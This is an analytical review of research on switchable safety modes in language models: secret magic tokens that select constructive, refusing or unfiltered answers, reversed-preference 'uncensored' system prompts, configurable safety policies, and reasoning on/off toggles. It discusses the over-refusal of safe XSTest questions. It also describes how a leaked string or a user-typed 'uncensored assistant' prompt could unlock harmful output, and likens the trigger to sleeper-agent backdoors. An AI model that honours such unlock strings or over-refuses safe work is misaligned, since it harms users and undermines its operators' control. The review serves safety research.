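In *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training*, published in August 2025, Jianfeng Si, Lin Sun and colleagues at Qiyuan Tech in Beijing trained one model to answer the same request in three ways. Two of these require full answers that fit the request, a harder task than that of Safe Transformer's refusing mode, which only had to produce one of twelve sentences. A string of eight random letters and digits in the system prompt controls which kind of answer the model gives. They call this string a magic token, although a language model would normally split it into several tokens.

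- In the constructive mode, the model gives a lawful and useful answer. If the request is dangerous, it explains the problem and steers the user towards something acceptable.
- In the unfiltered mode, it complies without regard to safety. This mode is for internal red-teaming, in which a company's own testers provoke harmful output to find weaknesses.
- In the refusing mode, it declines briefly.

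The company's server adds the string to the system prompt, where users do not see it. Ordinary users get the constructive mode. If a moderation filter flags a request, it can substitute the refusing string.

### One model writes all three answers

Si and colleagues started from Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba with eight billion parameters, and also used it to write the training data. They gave it each request with a written safety policy and asked for all three answers at once, each with its reasoning. They told it that the output was for safety research, that it must never decline the task, and that it should respond normally to harmless requests.

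The English policy came from AEGIS 2.0, a scheme of 14 risk categories with detailed guidance on what a model may and may not write. The Chinese policy was a list of risks from a Chinese regulation, without such guidance. This procedure produced 10,977 answers per mode in English and 16,521 in Chinese. Each answer entered the training data twice, once with its reasoning and once without, so the English safety data contain 65,862 examples across the three modes. The training data also included 39,792 examples of ordinary conversation (20,000 for Chinese) to keep the model fluent.

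Training consisted of plain SFT on the whole mixture. For a prompt x with a constructive answer y_c, an unfiltered answer y_u and a refusal y_r, the loss is

loss = −ln π(y_c | x, s_c) − ln π(y_u | x, s_u) − ln π(y_r | x, s_r)

where s_c, s_u and s_r are the three strings. Every prompt occurs with every string, so the data are fully paired. With three equally frequent modes whose answers never coincide, using the string saves ln 3, or 1.10 nats per answer. If the constructive and unfiltered answers to a harmless question follow the same distribution, the saving falls to 0.64 nats, and all of it comes from telling refusals apart from answers. On such questions, the model has no incentive to let the unfiltered string change what it writes.

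Safety labels can also be readable. *Towards Safety and Helpfulness Balanced Responses via Controllable Large Language Models* (2024) uses one numerical score for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. A random string, by contrast, has no meaning before training, and users cannot guess it from its purpose.

### How often each string works

Si and colleagues tested the English model on 4,714 prompts from five sets. Their in-house classifier labelled each answer as constructive, a refusal or unsafe. These are the averages over the five sets.

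| String in the system prompt | Constructive | Refusal | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive | 95.8% | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| Refusing | 11.4% | 88.6% | 0.0% |
| Unfiltered | 31.8% | 0.4% | 67.8% |

In nearly all the errors, the model gave a safe answer. The constructive string led to unsafe answers in at most 3% of cases on any set, and the refusing string led to none.

The figure for the unfiltered mode is low partly because some test questions are harmless, including 250 of the 450 in XSTest. The classifier counts ordinary answers to these questions as constructive. With the unfiltered string, half of the answers to XSTest were unsafe, but the rate was 71% on the 200 unsafe questions alone.

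But leaving out the safe XSTest questions raises the average over the five sets only from 67.8% to 72%. The rate was 87% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and between 65% and 70% on the three remaining sets. Some prompts in those sets may also allow a harmless answer, but on 29% of the unsafe XSTest questions the unfiltered string did not produce the behaviour it was trained for.

The same figures also imply that the model gave unsafe answers to about a third of the safe questions. Half of its 450 answers were unsafe, which is 225. Of these, 142 were answers to unsafe questions (71% of 200), which leaves about 83 for the 250 safe questions. This fits badly with the claim that on such prompts the model "appropriately avoids introducing risks". The training prompts came from a safety dataset, so the model may have seen too few harmless requests to learn that the string should not change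 its answers to them.

In the refusing mode, the model declined 84% of the XSTest questions, so it must have refused at least 70% of the safe ones. As with Safe Transformer, this mode is useful only if the filter that selects it is accurate. Replying with a fixed sentence might work equally well.

### Where the gain in safety comes from

To compare training methods, Si and colleagues scored each answer 0 if it was unsafe, 1 if it was a refusal and 2 if it was constructive, and expressed the total as a percentage of the maximum. A model that refuses everything therefore scores 50%. The last row of the table is for the model with the constructive string in place.

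| Safety training of Qwen3-8B | English score | Chinese score |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 78.29 | 73.66 |
| SFT on constructive answers written alone | 77.55 | 66.60 |
| SFT on constructive answers written together with the other two | 93.03 | 89.13 |
| The same SFT, then preference training | 97.58 | 92.80 |
| SFT on all three answers with their strings | 97.55 | 95.03 |

Training with the strings matched SFT followed by DPO on average in English, and did better in Chinese. In English, the model with DPO did better on jailbreak prompts (97.75 against 95.50), which are requests disguised to get around safety training, but worse on HarmBench (93.17 against 94.83).

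The preference training ranked constructive answers above refusals and refusals above unfiltered answers. Si and colleagues call it DPO, but they used a related loss from work on noise contrastive alignment and trained for one pass through the data with one set of training parameters. The result shows that a single stage of SFT can match this particular two-stage recipe, but not that it can match DPO in general.

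The largest gain came from writing the three answers together, which raised the English score from 77.55 to 93.03. Neither of these models had a switch, and both learned only from constructive answers. Constructive answers written alone did not help. Si and colleagues attribute the difference to the contrast with the other two answers. One plausible mechanism is that a model with separate places for a refusal and a harmful answer is less likely to put either in the constructive place. They did not test whether the model has to write the opposed answers or only needs a description of them. A developer who wants a safe model but doesn't need a switch could adopt this step alone.

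Adding the refusals and unfiltered answers under their own strings raised the score by another 4.5 points. Quark had similarly worked better when bad text was kept under its own label than when it was discarded. But the model with strings also trained on more data. Both models made five passes, and each pass covered 105,654 examples instead of 61,746, counting the conversation examples. An equally long run on constructive answers would show how much of the 4.5 points comes from the contrast between the modes.

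### The Safety Alignment Margin

Si and colleagues also looked for the modes inside the model's output. Before a model chooses its first token, it computes a logit (an unnormalised score) for every token in its vocabulary, which for Qwen3 means about 150,000 numbers. They recorded this vector for each answer, labelled the answer as constructive, refusing or unsafe with their classifier, and measured how well the vectors with the same label cluster together. For answer i, the silhouette coefficient is

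s(i) = (b(i) − a(i)) / max{a(i), b(i)}

where a(i) is the average distance to the other answers with the same label, and b(i) is the average distance to the answers with the nearest different label. Distance here is cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two vectors and not on their length. The average of s(i) over all answers is the Safety Alignment Margin. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a value near zero means that the groups overlap.

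| Model | Safety Alignment Margin |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.033 |
| SFT on constructive answers written alone | 0.026 |
| SFT on constructive answers written together with the other two | −0.026 |
| The same SFT, then preference training | −0.013 |
| Model with strings, no string given | 0.031 |
| Model with strings, random string given | 0.051 |
| Model with strings, all three strings in turn | 0.131 |

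A margin of 0.131 is modest in absolute terms. If an answer's average distance is 0.20 to its own group and 0.23 to the nearest other group, its coefficient is 0.13, so the other group is only about 15% further away. By a common rule of thumb, even weak clustering starts at 0.25, though high values are hard to reach with so many dimensions. The margin is four times that of Qwen3-8B and five times that of the next model. The other two baselines have negative values, so ratios to them are meaningless. These figures don't support Si and colleagues' description of the margin as more than ten times that of most baselines.

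The comparison with the baselines has a more basic problem. Si and colleagues ran each baseline once on 1,000 jailbreak prompts, but ran the model with strings three times on the same prompts, once with each string. The baselines had no modes to separate, so their vectors could differ only because the prompts differed. They acknowledge that a margin does not naturally apply to such models, and that a low margin does not imply poor safety. A fairer baseline, which they did not report, would be the original Qwen model with three plain instructions, asking it to be constructive, to ignore safety or to refuse.

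The margin can show that the strings affect the answer from its first token. Most of the training signal for a control variable falls on that token, so the result confirms that training worked as expected. The margin may understate the effect, because the answers are grouped by the classifier's labels and not by the strings. For example, a constructive answer given under the unfiltered string counts towards the constructive group.

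Logits at the first token do not show whether the mode persists through the rest of the answer, so the margin is not evidence of robustness, although Si and colleagues present it that way.

### Missing and random strings

Si and colleagues also tested what happens when the string is absent or wrong, using a model trained on the English and Chinese data together.

| System prompt | English score | Chinese score |
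|---|---|---|
| Constructive string | 97.45 | 95.13 |
| No system prompt | 93.97 | 91.51 |
| Random string | 90.83 | 88.27 |
| Original Qwen3-8B | 78.29 | 73.66 |

The default behaviour is fairly close to the constructive mode. If the model had used each of its three modes a third of the time when given no string, it would have scored about 50. Si and colleagues attribute the safe default to what Qwen3-8B had already learned, but the original model scored 12 to 18 points lower than the combined model in these tests, so some of the constructive training must have affected the default, which is welcome here. The many examples of ordinary conversation may also have helped, if they came without a string.

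We cannot tell from these scores how often the default is unsafe. A score of 90.83 could mean that 18% of the answers were refusals and none were unsafe, or that 9% were unsafe and none were refusals. On English jailbreak prompts with a random string, the score was 83.35, so up to 17% of the answers could have been unsafe. Si and colleagues break down the answers for the three trained strings but not for these tests. A random string also scored lower than no string on all nine test sets, so the model responds somewhat differently to an unfamiliar string than to an empty system prompt.

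The combined model had a second control variable, a readable label that selected either the American or the Chinese safety policy. Its scores nearly equal those of the two separate models. But English prompts came with the American policy and Chinese prompts with the Chinese one, so the model could follow the right policy without using the label. The scores therefore don't support Si and colleagues' conclusion that labels can control which policy applies. A direct test would put the American label on a Chinese prompt and see whether the answer changes.

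### In-house and open evaluators

All the results so far depend on a classifier that Si and colleagues built. They checked it by hand on 2,540 answers and found it right in 97.5% of cases. The conference version, *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training*, adds that they never used it to produce training data. However, its scale gives the highest score to the kind of answer they trained the model to write, and a difference of 0.03 points between two training methods is far smaller than the classifier's error.

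An extended version adds three open evaluators, which decide by majority vote whether an answer is safe. Two more language models rate how fully each answer addresses the question, regardless of ethics, on a scale from 0 (a refusal) to 1. These are the averages over six test sets.

| Model | Answers judged safe | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 70.8% | 0.497 |
| Combined model, constructive string | 97.4% | 0.224 |
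| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI's open model) | 97.6% | 0.200 |

The committee's judgments confirm the main claim about safety. The committee was slightly stricter than the in-house score on English jailbreak prompts, judging 7.5% of the combined model's answers unsafe, whereas the in-house score implies at most 5.7%. Helpfulness fell by more than half, but fully answering a harmful request raises that rating, so much of the fall is intended.

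The two methods differ most on HarmBench. The in-house score rose from 60.33 for the original model to 96.00 for the combined one, but the committee had judged 99.0% of the original model's answers safe. If both evaluations are right, the original model mostly refused these requests, and training replaced the refusals with constructive replies. The open raters gave those replies an average of 0.029 for helpfulness, hardly more than a refusal would get. A reply that warns someone and suggests an alternative may still be better than a bare refusal, but only the in-house classifier measures that quality.

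Three findings rest on the in-house classifier alone: how reliably the strings select a mode, how the method compares with preference training, and how much writing answers together helps. The committee did not assess them.

### Secrecy as the only guard

Only the secrecy of its string protects the unfiltered mode. Eight random lower-case letters and digits allow 2.8 trillion combinations, so nobody is likely to find the string by guessing. The test with random strings supports this, but it mainly covers accidental activation. The string can also leak through logs, configuration files or staff, and a model can sometimes be induced to repeat its system prompt. How much a leak matters depends on whether the string works in a user's message, and Si and colleagues report no test of this.

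In *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, part of its security guidance for language-model applications, the software-security foundation OWASP warns developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. It recommends enforcing permissions in systems outside the model, where checks are deterministic and auditable. A leaked magic token also keeps working until someone retrains the model or blocks the token on the server, whereas an administrator can replace a leaked password in minutes.

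The unfiltered string has the same structure as the hidden triggers in "sleeper agents", which a later section discusses. Si and colleagues respond that their string is an explicit instruction for secure, auditable environments. This describes the string's intended users, but it gives no protection once other people have the weights.

Si, Sun and colleagues (2025) explain in their code repository, *LLMs Safety Control*, that they withheld the full model because of its unfiltered mode. They evidently did not consider secrecy sufficient for a public release. They instead released TinyR1-Safety-8B, a variant with constructive, refusing and general-purpose modes that replaces the secret strings with readable system prompts such as "Safety Mode: Positive". *MergeR1-32B*, a larger model from the same company, Qihoo 360, uses the same prompt for its constructive mode.

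The repository describes the released model's modes as safe, but the committee judged only 62.4% of the general-purpose mode's answers safe, a lower share than for the original Qwen3-8B. Since the original is also public, the release probably adds little risk.

For a hosted service, the simplest precaution is to keep the unfiltered behaviour off the public server. Only internal testers need it, so a company could train it as a separate LoRA adapter and load that adapter only on the testers' machines. The company would have to maintain two configurations, but a user who discovered a secret string couldn't use it to unlock the unfiltered behaviour.

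## Opposite system prompts with reversed preferences

A system prompt such as "You are an uncensored AI assistant" has a meaning before training, unlike a magic token, and a chat model already partly follows it. *Configurable Safety Tuning of Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data* (Gallego, 2024) used two opposite system prompts to control the model's behaviour and trained the model with DPO. The method needs only one pair of answers for each request, because it uses each pair under both prompts and reverses which answer is preferred.

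### One pair of answers, two training examples

The model first answers a request x without restrictions, which gives y₀. It then criticises its own answer and rewrites it as a harmless one, y₁. Ordinary DPO would train only on the preference for y₁. Gallego added two system prompts: s₁ asks for a helpful yet harmless assistant, and s₀ describes an uncensored one. Each pair of answers enters the training data twice, once with s₁ and y₁ preferred, and once with s₀ and y₀ preferred.

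With the system prompt s added, the margin inside the DPO loss is

m(s) = β·ln[π(y₁|x,s)/π₀(y₁|x,s)] − β·ln[π(y₀|x,s)/π₀(y₀|x,s)]

The loss for the two copies together is

loss = −ln σ(m(s₁)) − ln σ(−m(s₀))

Suppose x asks how to get onto a neighbour's wifi without permission. The answer y₀ explains how, and y₁ declines and suggests asking the neighbour. The same two answers are used under both system prompts, so nobody has to write a third. Before training, m is zero for both prompts and the loss is 2 ln 2, or 1.39. With β = 0.1, suppose training raises the log-probability of y₁ by 10 nats and lowers that of y₀ by 10. If this happens under both prompts, m is 2 for each and the loss is 0.13 + 2.13 = 2.25, which is higher than before training. If training instead raises y₀ and lowers y₁ by the same amounts under s₀, the loss is 0.13 + 0.13 = 0.25. The loss can fall below its starting value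 only if the model responds to the system prompt.

The reversal assumes that the two prompts call for exactly opposite preferences, so the pairs must come from requests that the two modes should answer differently.

Gallego trained two open chat models, OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B and SOLAR-Instruct-10.7B, and tested them on harmful requests. GPT-4 judged whether each answer matched its system prompt. The baseline was ordinary DPO on the same pairs, with s₁ as the only system prompt.

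| Model | Followed the harmless prompt | Followed the uncensored prompt |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes, untrained | 73% | 85% |
| OpenHermes, ordinary DPO | 96% | 12% |
| OpenHermes, reversed pairs | 100% | 100% |
| SOLAR, untrained | 88% | 65% |
| SOLAR, ordinary DPO | 100% | 0% |
| SOLAR, reversed pairs | 100% | 96% |

Ordinary DPO included no examples with s₀, yet it almost eliminated the uncensored behaviour. Adding the reversed copies prevented this leakage from the safe mode. The untrained models already followed both prompts most of the time, so the training made their existing ability to switch between them reliable.

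The paper does not give the number of test requests. Every percentage in the table matches a fraction of 26 (25 out of 26 is 96%, and 3 out of 26 is 12%), so the test may have used only 26 requests. A perfect score on 26 requests is compatible with a true failure rate of about 10%.

In a second experiment, Gallego added pairs with system prompts for either an honest assistant or a role-played persona. Average agreement with the four kinds of prompt rose from 0.85 to 0.98 for OpenHermes and from 0.67 to 0.96 for SOLAR. Average scores on four general benchmarks did not fall. A later release, *Configurable-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct*, has five kinds of system prompt, with separate ones for an uncensored assistant and a deliberately harmful one.

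### From two prompts to a scale

Gallego (2025), in *Configurable Preference Tuning with Rubric-Guided Synthetic Data*, extended the reversal to writing styles with intermediate levels. The starting point is a rubric, or marking scheme. One rubric rewards absurd, unconventional prose under five weighted criteria, including 15% for bending and breaking the language. Language models then produce the data:

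1. A teacher model receives a writing task, the rubric and a target score (low, moderate or extremely high), and writes an answer meant to earn that score.
2. The teacher condenses the rubric and target into a short system prompt.
3. Two answers to the same task with different targets form a pair, which enters the data twice. Under each system prompt, the preferred answer is the one written for that target.

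For a film review, the system prompt for an extremely high score specifies fragmented, illogical text, while the one for a low score specifies clear, conventional prose. The fragmented review is preferred under the first prompt and the clear one under the second. Under a prompt for a moderate score, a moderate review can be preferred to either of them, so pairwise comparisons can also teach the model a middle setting.

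The teachers, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, hit the extreme targets fairly well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their low-target answers 14 and 23 out of 100 on average, and their highest-target answers 96 and 98. Four rubrics with three levels each yielded 900 examples, which Gallego used to train LoRA adapters for five models. Claude also graded these models' answers, and an answer counted as accurate if its score fell in the intended band (up to 40, up to 92.5, or higher). The rank correlation measures whether higher targets led to higher scores.

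| Model | Accuracy, untrained | Accuracy, trained | Rank correlation, untrained | Rank correlation, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocinante-12B | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4-14B | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

Before training, Phi-4 and Qwen3 already put the levels in nearly the right order, so training mainly taught them how strongly to express the behaviour at each level. The untrained models were also at a disadvantage, because Claude graded with the full rubric while they saw only the short summary. Putting the full rubric in their prompts would have made a stronger baseline. Still, being able to replace a long rubric with a sentence or two is useful.

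The tests used the same twelve system prompts as the training data, so the results don't cover new prompts. Gallego leaves combinations of several attributes to future work.

### Settings that training did not cover

*Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024) did test new settings. Its control variable is a safety configuration, a plain-language description of what the model may write. A game studio's configuration, for example, allows graphic fights but not severed limbs.

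For training, they defined eight categories of risk, and each configuration allows a subset of them. With ten wording templates, this gives 2,560 possible configurations. They generated several answers to each request and gave each answer an error score: 0.1 for every allowed risk it contains, 3 for every forbidden risk, and 1 if it does not address the request. The preferred answer in a pair has the lower error and contains no forbidden risk.

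One of their examples is a request about stealing someone's identity, under a configuration that allows only financial crime. A full answer also violates privacy, so its error is 3.1, and a refusal with an error of 1 is preferable. If the configuration also allowed privacy violations, the full answer would have an error of 0.2 and would be preferable to the refusal. The preference therefore reverses only when a change in configuration changes which answer has the lower error. This avoids Gallego's assumption that the prompts always call for opposite preferences.

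Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 122,000 such pairs, using SFT and then DPO. They held out three categories (weapons, drugs and sexual content) and used them for three of the eight test configurations. They scored each answer's helpfulness from 0 to 1, made the score negative if the answer violated the configuration, and gave refusals zero.

| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Score, familiar configurations | Score, new configurations | Helpful but forbidden answers, new configurations |
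|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration in the prompt | 0.182 | 0.091 | 2.9% |
| Same, with five examples | 0.217 | 0.141 | 3.0% |
| After SFT | 0.238 | 0.189 | 15.8% |
| After SFT and DPO | 0.408 | 0.293 | 8.0% |

Both the trained and untrained models scored lower on the new configurations, so those configurations are probably harder in themselves. Compared with the prompt that included five examples, training added 0.191 on familiar configurations and 0.152 on new ones, so most of the gain carried over. SFT alone made the model too likely to give forbidden answers, and DPO corrected about half of that on the new configurations. Training with LoRA adapters in both stages reached only 0.280 and 0.192, so this kind of control may need larger changes to the weights than Gallego's writing styles did.

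The new categories still came in the familiar templates, so Zhang and colleagues also built CoSApien, which has five detailed configurations written by professional red-teamers and 40 requests for each. A human grader found 77% of the trained model's answers helpful and safe, and 8% helpful but unsafe. For the best prompting-only baseline, which used another variant of Llama 3.1, the figures were 64.5% and 23.5%. Both models had particular trouble with requests that were only partly allowed.

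Si, Sun and colleagues (2026) reuse the three behaviours of their magic tokens in *Beyond Static Alignment*, but let an operator choose one for each category of risk. Their system, PACT, can comply with questions on one topic and redirect or refuse questions on another. The model first writes the category of the request, then looks up the action, and then answers. A fixed global policy on dangers such as terrorism overrides the operator's choices and never allows compliance. They trained Qwen3-8B on 573,435 examples, using SFT alone.

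PACT was tested on 5,361 requests from five categories absent from its training data, and was randomly assigned to either comply with or redirect each one. On requests that the global policy did not catch, PACT scored 0.885 when it was supposed to comply and 0.228 when it was supposed to redirect. The best baseline, gpt-oss-20b, scored 0.541 and 0.309, so PACT's whole advantage came from complying when allowed. Without the written classification and lookup, PACT's average fell from 0.557 to 0.234, which suggests that explicit reasoning about the policy helps a great deal with unfamiliar categories. However, the same in-house model wrote these requests and most of the training requests, so their style was probably familiar to PACT.

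PACT did less well on CoSApien, where it averaged 0.680, compared with 0.685 for TinyR1-Safety-8B in its constructive mode. Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) state in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* that instruction-tuned models and separate safety classifiers often fail on new configurations. Their reward model, which judges answers against a written configuration, reached an F1 score of 94.6% on CoSApien but only 75.8% on another benchmark, DynaBench.

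### What a readable instruction gains and loses

With arbitrary strings, adding a new category of risk requires training the model on a new string. A sentence that names the category can work without further training, because the model has already learned the words. Sentences are also easy to combine, for example to allow violence and financial crime but nothing else. Arbitrary strings can be combined too if the model is trained for it, but they can't be used for a category that training left out.

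Readability alone is not enough, though. When Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, it scored 0.281 without a configuration and 0.251 with one. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o to remove most of its refusals. It still followed ordinary instructions well, but 24% of its answers under the familiar configurations were helpful ones that the configurations prohibited.

Readable prompts make it harder to tell which wordings will trigger a behaviour. A server can check whether a random string matches exactly, but an operator who writes "unfiltered" instead of "uncensored" has to test whether the model responds the same way to both. Gallego tested only the trained wordings in both papers. Zhang and colleagues' ten templates should make their model less dependent on any one phrase, and the handwritten configurations in CoSApien provide some evidence that it works with free wording.

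Users can also write instructions that resemble the control variable. Someone who types "you are an uncensored assistant" into the chat nearly reproduces Gallego's s₀, and a model that generalises well across wordings may be more likely to obey. Gallego did not test this. Zhang and colleagues recommend that the provider review every configuration and never let end users supply their own. They call their model robust because 98.7% of its answers to four sets of harmful requests were safe, about the same as before training. Those tests used a neutral system prompt, so they are good evidence about the default behaviour but do not show whether a user can insert a false configuration.

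PACT's fixed global policy limits what a configuration can allow. Si and colleagues included training examples of attempts to make this policy permissive and taught the model to refuse in those cases. When requests triggered the policy, 99.4% of the answers were safe in their own test, but only 83.3% were safe on CoSApien. They call the policy non-overridable, but it is learned behaviour and can fail.

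### The same pairs without a switch

Similar pairs can also fix a single behaviour. Butcher (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Counterfactual DPO*, generated one answer with a style instruction and another without it, or with the opposite instruction. He then removed the instructions from the prompt before training, so that the model learned the desired style as its default. In another variant, he kept an unwanted instruction in the prompt and trained the model to prefer the answer that ignored it. If y₁ is the desired answer and s₀ asks for its opposite, the methods differ only in what they pair with what:

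| Prompt during training | Preferred answer | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Request with s₁, and again with s₀ | y₁ with s₁, y₀ with s₀ | A switch |
| Request alone | y₁ | A new default |
| Request with s₀ | y₁ | A model that ignores s₀ |

Butcher trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on 1,000 examples to leave names out of news summaries. The original model mentioned 4.37 people and places per summary on average, or 1.25 when told to censor them. After training, the average was 0.20 without any instruction. Asking for full names raised it to 1.78, so the model still included names on request, but fewer than before training. Butcher then trained the model to ignore that request, which lowered the average to 0.32 when the prompt asked for names.

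## Switching step-by-step reasoning on and off

Gallego's system prompts control what a model will write. Trained switches more commonly control how much work a model does before it answers. A reasoning model first writes a long chain of thought, in which it tries approaches, checks results and corrects mistakes. This helps with hard problems but adds cost and delay on easy ones, so many developers offer hybrid models, which have one mode with this reasoning and one without.

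### The toggles in Llama-Nemotron and Qwen3

*Llama-Nemotron* (NVIDIA, 2025) presented three models with 8, 49 and 253 billion parameters, which NVIDIA calls the first open models with a toggle for reasoning. The control variable is a system prompt that reads "detailed thinking on" or "detailed thinking off". To train the toggle, NVIDIA sampled prompts from its reasoning data, where the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had written the long answers, and had ordinary Llama chat models answer the same prompts directly. It then added each answer to the SFT data under the matching system prompt, so each sampled prompt has a contrastive pair of answers.

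The dataset as a whole is less balanced, with about 29 million examples with thinking off and 3.9 million with thinking on. All 708,920 science examples have thinking on, so when a user turns thinking off for a science question, the model has to apply what it learned from mathematics, code and conversation.

With thinking on, the 8-billion-parameter model solved 95.4% of MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. With thinking off it solved 36.6%, while the Llama model it came from solved 50.4%. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, it scored 39.4% with thinking off, and the Llama model scored 25.3%. So with thinking off it did worse than the Llama model at mathematics, where it had millions of direct answers to learn from, but better at science, where it had none. Some reasoning may have carried over into the off mode for science, but the model may also just have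 learned more science. The 49-billion-parameter model's off mode nearly matched the model it came from on both tests, so it doesn't show this pattern.

NVIDIA also trained the largest model with reinforcement learning. One reward checked that the model put its reasoning between thinking tags when thinking was on and wrote no such tags when it was off. A model that reasoned at length in its visible answer with thinking off would still pass this check.

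Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, describe a different order of training. The larger Qwen3 models, from Alibaba, first learned to reason, through fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. A third stage, thinking mode fusion, added the other mode by SFT on two kinds of data:

- The thinking examples reuse prompts from the first stage, which covered mathematics, code, logic and science. The model wrote these answers itself, and the team kept the good ones.
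- The non-thinking examples cover a wider range, including translation, creative writing and role play as well as mathematics and code.

A flag in the user's message or the system prompt indicates whether the model should think before answering. Non-thinking answers begin with an empty thinking block, which is an opening tag followed immediately by a closing tag. Some training examples with thinking have no flag, so the model thinks by default.

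The two halves are not paired and cover different topics, so the prompt alone often indicates the mode. A request for role play, for instance, suggests the non-thinking half. The empty block partly compensates for this, because software can insert it at the start of the answer instead of relying on the model to follow the flag. But the block only determines how the answer begins, and the rest depends on what the model has learned to write after an empty block.

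On an in-house test in which the flag changes during a conversation, the 32-billion-parameter model's score rose from 88.7 after fusion to 98.9 after a final round of reinforcement learning that rewarded it for following the flag. The two stages slightly weakened its reasoning. In thinking mode, its score on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, fell from 83.8 to 81.4. With thinking off, it scored 31.0.

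Fusion also produced an intermediate setting that the model was not trained for. If an operator stops the thinking at a chosen length and inserts a sentence saying that time is limited, the model answers from the reasoning it has done so far. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the model having learned to answer both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

Most of the smaller Qwen3 models, including those with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, learned the switch by distillation instead of through the four stages. They first trained on a larger model's answers in both modes, then trained to match its output probabilities. Outside researchers have mostly tested these smaller models.

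### Reasoning that moves into the visible answer

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, compared Qwen3-8B with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older chat model that has no thinking mode. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B solved 63% of the problems with thinking on, averaging 11,395 tokens per answer. With thinking off, it solved 24%, averaging 4,062 tokens. The older model solved 7%, averaging 1,729 tokens.

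With thinking off, Qwen3-8B left its thinking block empty but sometimes wrote "wait" or "hmm" in the visible answer and corrected itself there. The researchers had another model, gpt-oss-20b, classify answers from the 4-, 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on three tests. It classified 92% to 100% of the answers written with thinking off as containing implicit reasoning, meaning reasoning outside the thinking block.

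The problem is smaller than this figure suggests, because an ordinary worked solution also counts as reasoning outside the block, and chat models wrote those long before thinking modes existed. The one prompt that Wang and colleagues print in full asks the model to reason step by step. They did not run the older model's answers through the same judge, so there is no baseline. Their word counts suggest much better separation. Across all answers to MATH500, Qwen3-8B wrote "wait" and similar words 83,703 times with thinking on and 646 times with it off.

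Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, ran a more careful test on six models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash. They turned thinking off, or to its lowest setting for Gemini, and asked only for a final answer in a fixed format. They used GPT-5.5 to judge whether the text before the answer contained a step of inference, such as a calculation or the elimination of an option. Repeating the question or stating a relevant fact did not count. Five people who labelled a sample agreed with GPT-5.5's judgements 98.8% of the time on average.

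| Type of question | Answers with visible inference, thinking off | Same, when also told to give no reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5.2% | 0.1% |
| Multiple choice | 45.6% | 5.4% |
| Open-ended mathematics | 99.7% | 62.0% |

The high rate that Wang and colleagues found therefore holds for open-ended problems, even in newer models and without a request for step-by-step reasoning, but not for questions with a short list of possible answers. To check that this wasn't just a difference in difficulty, Lei and colleagues rewrote the same numerical questions in all three forms for Qwen3-32B. Visible inference appeared in 37% of answers to the yes-or-no version, 87% for multiple choice and 90% for the open version.

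Models seem to write out steps when they need them. On open-ended problems, telling models to give no reasoning lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points across the five models whose thinking could be turned off completely. Starting the answer for the model, so that it had to fill in the result immediately, lowered accuracy from 84% to 33% in the four models that allowed this. An off mode that suppresses all written steps may therefore be undesirable when correct answers to such problems matter.

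Hybrid models remain common. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) tested Qwen3.5, Qwen3.8 and DeepSeek V4 with thinking on and off, and *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) ran Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and GLM-4.6V-Flash in a non-thinking mode. *Entertain, then Cancel* also found that thinking made 30 of 40 open models less likely to take "some" to mean "some but not all", or "or" to mean "one but not both". The switch can therefore change how a model interprets a question, as well as how long it works on it.

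### Four training choices

To find out what makes the off mode cleaner, Wang and colleagues trained hybrid models from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by SFT. They used only maths questions, with thinking answers from DeepSeek-R1 and short answers from NuminaMath, a collection of worked solutions. These are the Qwen results on MATH500 with thinking off.

| Change in training | Number of examples | Average tokens | Accuracy |
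|---|---|---|---|
| More data | 20,000 → 140,000 | 2,214 → 776 | 60.1% → 63.9% |
| Answers to different questions instead of the same ones | 40,000 | 1,438 → 943 | 62.1% → 61.8% |
| Two short answers per thinking answer instead of about one | 80,000 | 1,086 → 761 | 63.2% → 66.8% |
| Reasoning first, then both modes | 20,000 | 2,214 → 870 | 60.1% → 47.3% |

The original Qwen model used 609 tokens and solved 75.0%, so every hybrid was less accurate in this mode than the model it started from. The short solutions in the training data may be partly responsible, since training on them made the model's style terser.

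The switch was trained only on mathematics. More data steadily improved it on MATH500 but evidently did not make it work well in other subjects. On GPQA, the Qwen hybrid trained on 140,000 examples still used 4,583 tokens with thinking off, compared with 977 for the original model. The Llama hybrid's output on GPQA fell from 2,814 to 987 tokens as the data grew to 80,000 examples, then rose to 3,353 at 140,000.

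The table does not show thinking accuracy, which fell as the share of short answers grew. The total was fixed at 80,000, so every additional short answer replaced a thinking answer. When the mix went from twice as many thinking answers as short ones to a quarter as many, thinking accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 31.3% to 20.6%, and for the Llama model from 19.3% to 5.3%. Wang and colleagues describe thinking accuracy as largely unaffected, which fits the results on MATH500 better, where it fell only from 86.6% to 83.1%.

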